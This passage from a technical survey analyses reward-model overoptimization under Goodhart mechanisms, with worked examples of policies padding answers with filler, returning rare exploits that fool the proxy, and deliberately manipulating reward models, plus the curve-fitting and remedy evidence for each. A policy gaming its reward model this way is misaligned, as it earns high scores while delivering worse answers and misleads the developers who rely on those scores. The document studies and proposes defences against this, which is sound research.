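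Even unbiased error with light tails can limit what optimization achieves. In a footnote, *Catastrophic Goodhart* considers a standard normal gold reward V, with normal error of variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1 and no error otherwise. Very high proxy rewards then come almost entirely from responses in that middle range, because an error of 10 is far more likely than a gold reward of 10. The footnote gives the limit of average gold reward as 0, which appears to be a mistake. Within the middle range, responses near V = 1 need the least error to reach a high score, and smaller errors are so much more likely that the limit should be 1. Either way, average gold reward stays bounded under unlimited optimization, even though far better responses exist and the reward model scores them exactly.

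### Neglected attributes and limited resources

The error can also depend on quality without any randomness, when a proxy leaves out part of what people value and improving the rest uses up shared resources. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a world with several valued attributes, a limit on how high they can go together, and a proxy that covers only some of them.

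Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is their sum, but the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. No attribute can go below zero, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, so utility is 16 and the proxy is 2. Utility peaks at 20 when all four reach 5, where the proxy is 10. When revenue and engagement reach 7 and the others fall to 1, utility is back to 16 while the proxy has risen to 14. At the proxy's maximum, diversity and well-being are zero, and utility and the proxy are both 14.1. Utility rises at first because the system moves resources to the attributes that have less, then falls because it keeps moving them after those attributes have more.

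Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimization settles on a final state, every neglected attribute ends at its minimum. They also give the exact condition under which optimizing any continuous, increasing but incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to any given level u or lower, provided that a neglected attribute can get bad enough. The condition is that for every u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that moving far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. The result doesn't depend on the optimization algorithm. For the condition to hold, it can be enough that each attribute adds less utility as it increases, or that it gets harder to increase.

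An answer of fixed length has a similar constraint, since a longer confident summary leaves less room for caveats. If labellers reward confidence and rarely check caveats, the reward model may learn to do the same. But the theorem is about optimization carried to its limit, and a KL penalty may stop the policy while the trade is still worthwhile. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe by maximizing a proxy, unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also proves that, for any amount of information, maximizing some proxy improves on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

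Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to have the optimizer hold the neglected attributes constant, so that every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain, but this means protecting attributes that nobody has listed. The second is to keep updating the proxy so that it covers whatever matters most at the moment. This guarantees improvement only if the optimizer wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough between updates.

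### A rare exploit

Best-of-n can fail even when a reward model's error depends only slightly on quality, as a constructed example shows. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward for 99.9% of the starting policy's responses, and the gold rewards of these responses follow a standard normal distribution. The remaining 0.1% are exploits, with a gold reward of −2 and a proxy reward higher than that of any non-exploit. Best-of-n returns an exploit whenever the batch of n responses contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Otherwise it returns the best response in the batch.

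| n | Chance of returning an exploit | Average gold reward | Average gold reward with no exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.08 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.07 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | −2.00 | 3.85 |

Gold reward peaks at about n = 80, and by n = 1,000 it is slightly below the starting average of −0.002. An error independent of gold reward could not push it below that average. The error here is neither random nor heavy-tailed. If the exploits all have a proxy reward of 6, for instance, the error is 8 for them and 0 for everything else.

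The usual checks would not reveal the problem. This reward model ranks about 99.8% of random pairs correctly, and a test set of 1,000 pairs would contain about two exploits. When exploits score 6, the correlation between proxy and gold reward is 0.97. A straight line fitted to the two has a slope of 0.95, which would suggest that nearly all of the proxy gain is real.

The size of the overestimate doesn't affect best-of-n, which uses only the ranking, but it does affect KL-penalized training. When the reward model scores exploits at 6, the optimal policy's gold reward peaks at only about 0.58, near β = 1.3. At β = 1, a fifth of the policy's responses are exploits and gold reward is 0.41. At β = 0.5, 96% are exploits and gold reward is −1.83.

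## What each mechanism predicts about scaling and remedies

All four mechanisms predict that the gap between proxy and gold reward grows as optimization continues. Their predictions differ on whether gold reward eventually falls and which remedies should help. Here, regressional Goodhart means random error that is independent of quality and roughly normally distributed. Adversarial Goodhart includes both accidental discovery of a reward model's weak points and deliberate manipulation.

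### A reward model that scores length

Suppose the informativeness I of the starting policy's responses to a prompt follows a standard normal distribution, and quality consists of informativeness alone, so V = I. Informative responses tend to be longer because facts take words to convey, but some responses are also wordier than others:

length = 200 + 50·I + 50·W words,

where the wordiness W is standard normal and independent of I. The reward model scores only length, as U = (length − 200)/50. Then U = I + W, and the error is Z = W.

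Best-of-n selects from responses the policy already writes. A long response is usually both wordier and more informative than average, so m(u) = u/2. The winner of 100 samples is on average 178 words longer than a typical response. Its proxy reward is 3.55 and its gold reward is 1.77, the same as with random error, even though length itself doesn't improve quality. Suppose the policy instead adds 178 words of filler to its typical responses. The proxy reward is again 3.55, but the gold reward stays at zero because the responses are no more informative. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant's original post, uses this contrast to distinguish causal Goodhart from the other three types.

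Reinforcement learning could raise the score either way. Shifting the average of I or of W by an amount a requires a²/2 nats of KL divergence. Gaining 3.55 points requires 3.15 nats if both contribute equally and 6.30 if filler alone does. The exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective therefore increases both, and quality rises. A trained policy may miss that optimum, since filler is probably easier to learn than informativeness. It may also have no more facts to add, and then only filler can raise the score.

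Gold reward levels off if the filler is useless and falls only if the filler lowers quality. If every 50 words of filler lower quality by 0.1, the padding policy loses 0.36 in quality. Best-of-n would still improve quality, because the slope of m(u) only drops from 0.5 to 0.45.

### More optimization, more data and larger models

Extremal Goodhart predicts that gold reward rises and then falls, but the fall may come too late to observe. For problems with right and wrong answers, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates where the turning point lies. Let right and wrong answers have normally distributed scores with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If wrong answers score lower on average but vary more, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

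n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

When right answers have a lead of 1 point and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, n* is about 3,000, but increasing the lead to 1.5 points raises n* to about 66 million. A modest improvement in the reward model could therefore move the decline beyond the range of any practical experiment, and the results would look like regressional Goodhart. Adversarial Goodhart should instead produce an abrupt drop when training reaches a weak point in the reward model, perhaps at different times in different runs.

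More preference data of the same kind should shrink a gap caused by random error. If four times as many comparisons cut the error variance from 1 to 0.25, the gold reward of best-of-100 rises from 1.77 to 2.24. More data reduces extremal failures more slowly. A kind of response that the starting policy writes once in 10,000 samples appears about 20 times in 100,000 pairs, and a kind that it never writes doesn't appear at all. Most of the reward model's weak points are also rare in the data, so more data is slow to correct them too.

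More data can reduce a reward model's reliance on a spurious feature only if some comparisons contradict that feature. In the length model, the longer response is less informative in a quarter of random pairs. A reward model that can detect informativeness should therefore learn to ignore length, while one too small to detect it will keep relying on length however much data it gets. Some datasets contain almost no counterexamples. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) describes a simulated feeding robot that approached the patient's mouth from the front in nearly all its training runs. The reward model learned to favour a low signed distance between spoon and mouth, so moving the spoon behind the head scored higher than feeding the patient. More approaches from the front would not have corrected this.

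A larger reward model should reduce errors due to limited capacity, but not those due to wrong labels. It may also extrapolate better and so postpone an extremal decline, which is how Gao and colleagues interpret their results on model size. It is unclear whether a larger model would have fewer weak points or just different ones.

Making the policy more capable changes little under regressional Goodhart. If its responses vary less in quality, selecting among them raises gold reward less, but still doesn't lower it. Extremal failures may come sooner if the policy's writing differs more from the training comparisons. In the length model, the policy could use its extra ability to add either facts or filler. Only deliberate manipulation clearly predicts that results get much worse once the policy is capable enough.

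### Why each remedy should work or fail

Averaging several reward models reduces the part of their error that they don't share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) analyses a case where each of J models has an error c + u, with c common to all of them and u independent. The error variance of the average is Var(c) + Var(u)/J. If both parts have variance 0.5, averaging four models raises the gold reward of best-of-100 from 1.77 to 1.97, and no number of models can raise it above 2.05. Random error can be shared too, because models trained on the same wrong labels share the resulting errors. Models trained on comparisons that long answers usually win likewise share a bias towards length. Weak points and failures on unfamiliar text may differ between models, so averaging can also help with those.

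A penalty on disagreement lowers the score of responses that the models rate differently. Disagreement depends only on u, so it does not reveal a preference for length that all the models share. If random error is equally large for all responses, disagreement varies only by chance, and the penalty adds little to averaging. The penalty should work best on extremal failures, if the models extrapolate differently. It should also help against weak points that only one model has, although a manipulative policy could still exploit those that the models share. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalizes unfamiliar responses directly and proves that this beats plain best-of-n when the true reward is linear and several other strong assumptions hold.

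Under random error alone, a stronger KL penalty shrinks the gap between proxy and true reward but lowers quality, since the highest-scoring response is still the best choice. Under extremal Goodhart, the penalty can stop the policy before true reward declines, and in the length model it discourages heavy padding. Whether it keeps the policy from exploiting weak points in the reward model depends on how much the model overestimates those responses. For example, if a policy always writes a kind of response that the initial policy writes one time in a million, its KL divergence is 13.8 nats. At β = 0.1 the penalty is about 1.4 points, so the policy still benefits if the proxy reward rises by more than that. To show that a penalty does more than stop training early, an experiment must compare policies at equal KL divergence.

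Fresh labels on the policy's own outputs cover responses that the original comparisons missed. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from a curve they fitted to reinforcement learning, gold = d(A − B log d), where A and B are constants and they attribute B mostly to extremal Goodhart. If k rounds of labelling each cover a distance d/k, gold reward becomes

d(A − B log d + B log k).

The A term, which reflects random error, stays the same, since each new reward model makes new random errors. By this formula, four rounds make the peak of gold reward four times as high and put it four times as far out. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds, since this growth cannot continue indefinitely. Fresh labels should also correct a bias towards length if labellers compare padded answers with plain ones, but not if all the new answers contain the same amount of filler.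 Fresh labels can also remove a weak point that the policy is exploiting, which helps until the policy finds another.

Controlling for a feature can also remove credit for quality. Suppose a reward model gives equal weight to informativeness and length, so that U = I + W/2, where W is filler. Subtracting the length term leaves a perfect ranking by informativeness. But a developer who doesn't know the weights might fit a line to scores against length and keep the remainder, (I − W)/4. This removes some of the credit for informativeness, and the gold reward of best-of-100 drops from 2.24 to 1.77. The corrected score does penalize filler, however, so it could still improve reinforcement learning. If it improved reinforcement learning but harmed best-of-n, that would be good evidence of causal Goodhart. If length improves answers up to a point, as in the extremal version, limiting its contribution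 should work better than removing it. Neither correction would affect random errors or exploits unrelated to length.

Bounding the reward is a remedy for heavy-tailed error because it prevents rare, enormous scores from dominating training. It also reduces the reward for an exploit and can stop padding from increasing the reward beyond the limit. But it doesn't correct a wrong ranking, so best-of-n would still return rare exploits once n is large enough. A bound can also do harm when real stakes are heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives the example of a stock-trading agent, which would lose its incentive to consider huge gains and losses.

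Developers can also search for overrated responses, label them and add them to the training data. Random errors have no pattern, so correcting some does little for the rest. A bias towards length is systematic, so marking a batch of padded answers as bad should reduce it everywhere. Correcting extremal failures should help with similar responses but perhaps not with more extreme ones. If the reward model has weak points, a new search may find new exploits. The useful measurement is how far the correction spreads beyond the exploits in the training set.

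### Predictions compared

| Change | Regressional | Extremal | Causal | Adversarial | Separates the mechanisms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More optimization | Gap grows, no decline | Gap grows, then decline | Gap grows, gold levels off; decline if the feature does harm | Sudden gap and decline | Yes: a decline requires more than regressional |
| More data of the same kind | Gap shrinks | Small effect on gap and decline | Both persist unless pairs contradict the feature | Small effect on gap and decline | Partly |
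| Larger reward model | Gap shrinks | Gap shrinks, decline comes later | Both shrink if the model can detect real quality | Unclear | No |
| More capable policy | Similar gap, no decline | Gap and decline may come sooner | Unclear | Both much worse if manipulation is deliberate | Yes: deliberate manipulation |
| Averaging reward models | Helps with unshared error | Helps if models extrapolate differently | Little help | Helps if weak points differ | Partly: shared from unshared error |
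| Penalizing disagreement | Little beyond averaging | Helps if models extrapolate differently | Little help | Helps if weak points differ | Partly |
| KL penalty | Smaller gap, lower quality | Can prevent the decline | Limits padding | Fails if the overestimate is large | Partly: regressional from the rest |
| Fresh labels on policy outputs | Little beyond extra data | Postpones the decline | Helps if pairs contrast the feature | Helps until the next exploit | No, except regressional |
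| Controlling a feature | Little help | Limiting it works best | Removing its direct effect works best | Helps only if the exploit uses it | Partly |
| Bounding the reward | No help unless tails are heavy | Little help if the ranking is wrong | Limits padding | Limits the payoff | Mainly identifies heavy tails |
| Training on exploits | Little lasting help | Helps with similar responses | Helps wherever the feature occurs | New exploits appear | Yes, by how far the correction spreads |

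### What a remedy's success shows

A successful remedy is evidence for a mechanism only to the extent that the remedy would have failed under the alternatives. By Bayes' rule, the odds of mechanism A against mechanism B after a success are the earlier odds multiplied by

P(success | A) / P(success | B).

Suppose extremal and causal Goodhart seem equally likely, and fresh labels would work with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.8 under the second. Success would then raise the probability of extremal Goodhart only from 50% to 53%. Failure would be more informative, lowering it to 33%.

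A direct intervention can distinguish causal from extremal Goodhart much better. Suppose experimenters add filler to ordinary answers, and the proxy reward rises while the gold reward stays the same. If the chance of that result is 0.9 under causal Goodhart and 0.1 under extremal Goodhart, the probability of the causal explanation rises from 50% to 90%.

Controls can also help show why a remedy works. Fresh labels cover new responses but also add data, so a fair comparison gives another reward model the same number of extra labels on the starting policy's outputs. If only the labels on new outputs help, a shortage of data is probably not the explanation, but extremal and causal Goodhart both remain possible. To study averaging across reward models, experimenters can compare averages of models trained on the same set of labels with averages of models trained on separately collected sets. A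 large advantage for separately collected sets would suggest that label errors matter.

A remedy can work in a well-controlled experiment and still suggest the wrong mechanism if one mechanism contributes to another. Tien and colleagues found that noisy preference labels made their robots' reward models generalize worse, so cleaner labels might help by correcting a spurious feature as well as by reducing random error. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise in the gold reward, the measure of true quality, looks exactly like an error shared by all the reward models. This noise would make averaging seem less effective than it is.

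## Evidence from the shape of gold-reward curves

Gao and colleagues made the first attempt to attribute overoptimization to particular Goodhart mechanisms. They plotted gold reward against the amount of optimization, fitted a formula with two constants to each curve, and linked each constant to a mechanism. The decline in gold reward they observed under best-of-n rules out the simplest kind of random error. The rest of the attribution is much less secure, because different mechanisms can produce exactly the same curve.

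### The fitted formulas

Most of the experiments optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against proxies trained on the 6-billion-parameter gold model's labels. Gao and colleagues used best-of-n and also proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, mostly without a KL penalty. They shifted all rewards so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold reward to have variance 1. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold reward well:

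best-of-n: gold = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between reward models. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. The two constants in the second formula are the A and B from the earlier discussion of fresh labels. Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
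|---|---|---|
| Peak at d = | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward back to zero at | 2 times the peak's d | 2.72 times the peak's d |

The best-of-n gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), which a figure caption in the paper wrongly gives as the maximum gold reward. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, or about n = 1,400, with a gold reward of 1.25.

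Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula is more of a convenient approximation. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot be right when d is very small. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixed the slope but made extrapolation substantially worse. A power law, d(α − βd^γ), fitted best when γ was small, which makes it nearly the same as the logarithmic formula.

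Later work suggests that the logarithmic formula fits many curves of this shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments in place of gold reward. The logarithmic formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n formula, did about as well. *RePO* (2025) reports that the logarithmic formula also fits when d is the average margin by which the policy favours the chosen responses in training, rather than a distance from the starting policy. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for any account of what the constants mean.

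### Reward model size, data and policy size

Larger reward models gave higher gold rewards and smaller values of β. For best-of-n, α and β changed approximately logarithmically with the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fit every size, and only β changed.

Training on more comparisons also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, though the constants followed no clean trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons left gold reward unchanged, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. The validation loss was 0.684 after the four passes and 0.655 after the single pass, compared with 0.693 for guessing.

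Gao and colleagues also found what they call weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust to best-of-1,000 selection, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. Random error would produce this pattern, because accuracy on ordinary pairs would then determine the gold reward of the selected responses. Failures at the extremes could produce it too, if whatever improves a reward model on ordinary responses also improves it on unusual ones.

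Policy size mattered less than expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the proxy–gold gap was also almost the same. If the larger policy had written text further from the reward model's training data, or had been better at finding the reward model's weak points, its gold reward should have peaked at a lower KL divergence. However, two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

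### Which mechanism each constant should measure

Gao and colleagues start by assuming that the proxy's error is independent and normally distributed. Gold reward then rises in proportion to d, but more slowly than proxy reward. They therefore interpret α as the slope of gold reward that remains after random error, and the difference between the proxy's slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart. Gold reward can't decline under this assumption, so β must have another cause, which they think is mostly extremal Goodhart. The fall in β with reward model size would then mean that larger reward models are more robust.

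No constant in the gold-reward curves separately represents causal or adversarial Goodhart, because Gao and colleagues expected causal Goodhart to look like regressional Goodhart and adversarial Goodhart not to occur.

When Leo Gao summarized the paper on LessWrong, a commenter objected that there was no reason for Goodhart effects to separate so neatly into terms of a formula. Gao replied that some regressional effects do separate cleanly, those where the error meets the assumptions of the paper's proof, but agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry". The objection is stronger than that exchange suggests, and it applies to both constants.

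### Does α measure random error?

The interpretation of α requires proxy reward to rise linearly with d, but Gao and colleagues found that it did so only roughly. They could not find a satisfactory formula for proxy reward, and the best-of-n results curved slightly downward, so a straight line fitted them poorly. If proxy rewards were normally distributed, the results would curve slightly upward, with the ratio of proxy reward to d rising by about 5% between n = 2 and n = 10,000. The downward curve suggests that the highest proxy rewards were less extreme than they would be under a normal distribution.

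The difference in slopes also depends on the proxy's units. Gao and colleagues rescaled each proxy to match the gold model's confidence on held-out pairs as closely as possible. This rescaling approximates the Bayesian correction for random error. In the earlier example, where the proxy reward is 2d and the gold reward is d, halving the proxy removes the difference in slopes even though half the proxy's variance is still error. A gap that remains after a successful rescaling must come from something else.

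The reinforcement learning results conflict more directly with the random-error model. Because log 1 = 0, α in these fits is the gold reward at d = 1, so a shared α means that every fitted curve has the same gold reward after 1 nat of divergence. The random-error model instead predicts a gold reward at d = 1 of 0.64 for a reward model with 65% accuracy and 1 for one with 75%. Reward models with 3 million and 3 billion parameters should differ in accuracy, yet one α was enough for all of them. Perhaps early training gains depend more on what the policy learns easily than on the reward model's precision, in which case α is weak evidence about random error.

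In the reinforcement learning formula, changing the units of KL divergence can mix β into α. Converting from nats to bits leaves the form of the formula the same, but the new α is 0.83(α + 0.18β). Two reward models with the same α but different β in nats would therefore have different values of α in bits. In the best-of-n formula, a change of units only rescales each constant.

### Does β measure failure at the extremes?

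For best-of-n, the fitted formula follows from a simple assumption about the conditional mean curve m(u). Suppose the proxy reward is standard normal under the starting policy and

m(u) = au − bu².

As before, weighting each response by e^(λU) moves the average proxy reward to λ, leaves its variance at 1 and gives a KL divergence of λ²/2, so λ = √2 · d. The average of U² is now λ² + 1, so the expected gold reward is aλ − b(λ² + 1). Subtracting the starting policy's average, −b, leaves

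gold = aλ − bλ² = √2 · a · d − 2b · d².

This is exactly d(α − βd), with α = √2 · a and β = 2b. Best-of-n selects in a similar way, so its curve is close to this one. In this model, α measures the slope of m at the starting policy's average score and β measures how sharply m bends downward, regardless of why m has that shape.

Two versions of the earlier length example show this. In the extremal version, the reward model scores only length, and quality is 0.71L − 0.1L², where L is length in standard deviations from the mean. Longer answers are better up to about 3.5 standard deviations, a length that only about one sampled response in 4,000 exceeds, and worse beyond it. In the causal version, the proxy reward is I + W, informativeness plus wordiness, as before, but quality is now I − 0.2W², so an answer is worse if it is either padded or too terse. Both versions give

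gold = d(1 − 0.2d),

and their best-of-n curves are also identical. No amount of curve fitting could tell them apart. A simple intervention could, because lengthening ordinary answers by one standard deviation raises quality by 0.61 on average in the extremal version, while adding one standard deviation of wordiness lowers it by 0.2 in the causal one.

Even independent normal error can contribute to β, because m can bend when gold rewards are not normal, although this error cannot make m fall. Suppose quality has a ceiling that most responses come close to, the shortfall follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the error is standard normal. Under exponential weighting, gold reward rises by 0.50 at d = 0.83 and by 0.67 at d = 1.56. The formula that passes through those points has α = 0.80 and β = 0.24 and predicts a peak at d = 1.7, but gold reward never declines. At d = 3 it has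 risen by 0.80, while the formula predicts 0.27. The ceiling gives the distribution of quality a long lower tail, and milder versions of this skew occur in practice. Aouad and colleagues examined a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores on four prompts, with 8,192 responses each, and all four distributions were skewed in this direction.

Independent normal error is therefore compatible with a positive β, but not with the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues observed under best-of-n. Their case for a further mechanism stands, but it doesn't follow that β measures that mechanism's size or that the mechanism is extremal.

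α and β also depend on the starting policy. In the length examples, starting from a policy whose average proxy reward is one standard deviation higher would cut α from 1 to 0.72, even though the reward model and its errors would be the same, because optimization would begin further along the bend. The same effect can therefore appear in β for one policy and in α for another.

The formula also doesn't justify conclusions about unlimited optimization. Gao and colleagues note that the β term implies an unbounded loss of gold reward in the limit, but best-of-60,000 reveals almost nothing about responses rarer than one in 60,000, where m could flatten or turn upward. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much the highest-scoring responses can affect best-of-n results. If two reward models have the same m except in the top fraction δ of scores, their best-of-n results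 differ by at most nδ times the range of gold reward. For the top millionth of scores and n = 1,000, the difference is at most 0.1% of the range.

### What the number of turns reveals

The curve's turning points are more informative about m than the curve's fitted constants are. Gui and colleagues prove that a best-of-n curve never has more turns than m. If gold reward rises and then falls, m must also rise somewhere and then fall. But m can rise and then fall without gold reward doing the same, because averaging over the selected scores can smooth out the turn.

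The curve has at most one turn if m itself turns only once. Khalaf and colleagues state a stronger theorem, that the curve has at most one turn whatever the gold reward looks like, but a counterexample shows that this is too strong. Suppose m is 0 for the lower half of the scores, 1 from there to the top 1%, and 0 within the top 1% except for the top 0.01%, where it is 1 again. Expected gold reward is then 0.90 at n = 10, 0.06 at n = 500 and 0.99 at n = 50,000. In a case like this, someone who stops increasing n at the first decline could miss a later recovery, though nothing suggests that real reward models often behave this way.

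A gold-reward curve that rises and then falls is also compatible with several error distributions. In simulations, Gui and colleagues produced this shape with independent heavy-tailed error and with normal error that was more variable for worse responses. One of the simulated reward models whose curve declined still ranked 83% of pairs correctly. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* explains why accuracy predicts such declines poorly. For problems with right and wrong answers, going from one sample to two improves the result exactly when a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. At large n, the result depends on which kind of answer has the higher extreme scores, so the start and end of a curve reflect different properties of the reward model.

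### Reinforcement learning does more than reweight by score

If reinforcement learning only reweighted responses by their scores, we could infer m from its curves just as we can from best-of-n curves. Three of Gao and colleagues' results suggest that reinforcement learning does more than reweight responses.

Their two methods needed different formulas. With normal proxy rewards and a quadratic m, exponential weighting gives the best-of-n formula, so a policy close to the optimum of the penalized objective should also have followed that formula.

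Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in reward. Exponential weighting reaches any given average proxy reward with the least possible divergence, so the trained policies must have been far from that optimum. Some of their divergence did not raise the proxy reward, and part of this excess may have come from shifting probability among responses with equal scores.

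The clearest evidence comes from plotting gold reward against proxy reward, which removes KL divergence from the comparison. The curves for reinforcement learning and best-of-n then look much more alike, but they still differ. Reinforcement learning starts with a lower gold reward for a given proxy reward, but later peaks at a higher gold reward than best-of-n.

The early shortfall could come from reweighting alone. When m bends downward, a wider spread of scores lowers average gold reward, and exponential weighting leaves a wider spread than best-of-n. In the length examples, the variance of the standardized scores stays at 1 under exponential weighting but falls to 0.18 under best-of-100.

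The higher peak is harder to explain, because a policy that reweights by score could beat best-of-100 at the same average proxy reward only by narrowing the scores further, which would add at most 0.02 in the length examples. The trained policies probably moved towards better responses among those with similar scores. This evidence is only suggestive, since the plots average over many prompts and real proxy rewards aren't exactly normal. Still, it means that a decline under reinforcement learning doesn't measure m, and that β for reinforcement learning reflects both errors in the reward model and whatever the training algorithm changes.

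### How often later experiments find a decline

The rise and fall has appeared in other groups' experiments, but not reliably under best-of-n. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) repeated the design with open models, using a gold model trained on human preferences. It reproduced the trends with reward model size and data, and PPO overoptimized more as training continued. Under best-of-n, overoptimization was hard to see at feasible sample sizes, so the experimenters made it visible by training the proxies on labels with 25% noise.

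Khalaf and colleagues reused that experiment's 12,600 responses to each prompt and trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. In the noisy-label runs they plot, gold reward under best-of-n rises and then falls.

There are two possible explanations for why label noise, the standard source of random error, helps produce a decline that random error supposedly cannot cause. The noise may weaken the proxy's preference for good responses, so that overrated bad ones overtake them at a smaller n, or it may make the reward model rely more on superficial features. In both cases, label noise would bring forward the decline even though the finished reward model's error is not independent of quality.

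Gui and colleagues provide the widest survey, using public data in which 13 reward models scored 32 responses per prompt on five tasks. They measured correctness instead of a gold model's score. Only one of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, Eurus-RM-7B on a set of programming problems, showed a clear rise and then fall. Its accuracy peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower by n = 32. Three other reward models lowered accuracy on the same problems from the start, by 7.6 to 17.1 points at n = 32. Those three cases don't fit well with the usual explanation that the proxy is good on ordinary responses and fails only at the extremes.

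Most of the other curves could still turn down later, since 32 samples amount to only 2.5 nats. So Gui and colleagues also generated 256 answers for each problem in two sets of math problems and scored them with four reward models. None of the eight curves clearly declined, in the statistical sense, when the reward models were given the question and answer in the normal way.

Removing the question produced one clear decline. Tulu, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, then peaked at n = 4 on the harder problems and lost 6.0 points by n = 256. When the question was masked but the usual chat format was kept, the same answers produced a decline of only 0.8 points, which was within the margin of error. The change in format therefore probably contributed to the larger decline, which would make this a failure on unfamiliar input. The first curve alone could not have distinguished this from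 an inability to judge answers without knowing the question.

### How the peak grows with preference data

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how data affects the curve. Aouad and colleagues (September 2026) propose one for its peak. They argue that with M comparisons, the largest possible gain in gold reward is of the order of

√min(log M, KL).

The argument treats the gold rewards of different responses as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about any others. If a fraction p of responses is relevant to a given prompt, the policy can make an informed choice among about 2pM of them at most, and the best of N normal draws exceeds the mean by roughly σ√(2 log N). Together with the limit that KL divergence sets, this gives

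gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}).

For example, with M = 300,000 comparisons and one relevant response in a thousand, the limit stops rising at 3.6σ, when divergence reaches 6.4 nats. Aouad and colleagues also show how to come within a constant factor of this limit by comparing every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses, which reveals the set's complete ranking.

The theory predicts that gold reward stops rising, not that it falls. In the construction that nearly reaches the limit, the proxy reward is the expected gold reward given the labels, so there is no proxy–gold gap. The independence assumption also rules out the inferences a reward model normally makes about one response from similar ones. Reliance on length and failure on unfamiliar text both depend on such inferences, so we cannot use the theory to identify which mechanism limits a real reward model.

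The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues found the highest average gold reward under best-of-n up to n = 8,192, on 128 new prompts. They then fitted a + b · f(M) to ten such peaks, trying several functions f. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the shares of variance explained (R²) were:

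| f(M) | R² |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results clearly favour logarithmic growth over growth with M or √M. They hardly distinguish log M from √log M, because over this range √log M deviates from a straight line in log M by at most 4% of its total rise. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √log M did (0.954 against 0.951). The paired tests favoured √log M only for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. Larger datasets also covered more prompts, with 300 comparisons for each prompt, so the trend may reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of comparisons.

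Aouad and colleagues repeated the analysis with exponential weighting and found nearly the same results, but they reweighted existing samples rather than training a policy. Their fits also use only the peak of each curve, so a proxy whose gold reward levelled off after the peak would contribute the same data point as one whose gold reward collapsed.

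## Measurements of how reward model error is distributed

Very different errors can produce the same curve, so a curve's shape doesn't identify the mechanism. A more direct approach is to score many responses and examine the scores and errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* examined the upper tail of two reward models' scores and found it mostly light, which makes the decline that Gao and colleagues observed harder to explain. Studies that compare scores with quality among the top-scoring responses suggest an explanation, because they found that on some tasks the responses a reward model scores highest are worse than average.

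### The upper tails of two reward models

The two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, each scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The text names Llama 7B-chat as the second scorer, but the plots show Starling's scores. Starling also scored 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat, each up to 133 tokens long.

The experimenters judged the tails in two ways. One was a Q–Q plot, which plots the sorted scores against the values expected from a reference distribution. For example, the highest of 16,000 scores should be about 4 standard deviations above the mean if the reference is normal, and about 10 times the mean if it is exponential. If the scores follow the reference, the points form a straight line. With an exponential reference, the line of points bends downward at the upper end if the tail is light and gets steeper if it is heavy.

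The Hill estimator averages log(score/cutoff) over the k highest scores, where the cutoff is the next highest score. If P(U > t) falls as t^(−a), the average stays near 1/a over a range of values of k. If the tail is light, the average drifts toward zero as the cutoff rises.

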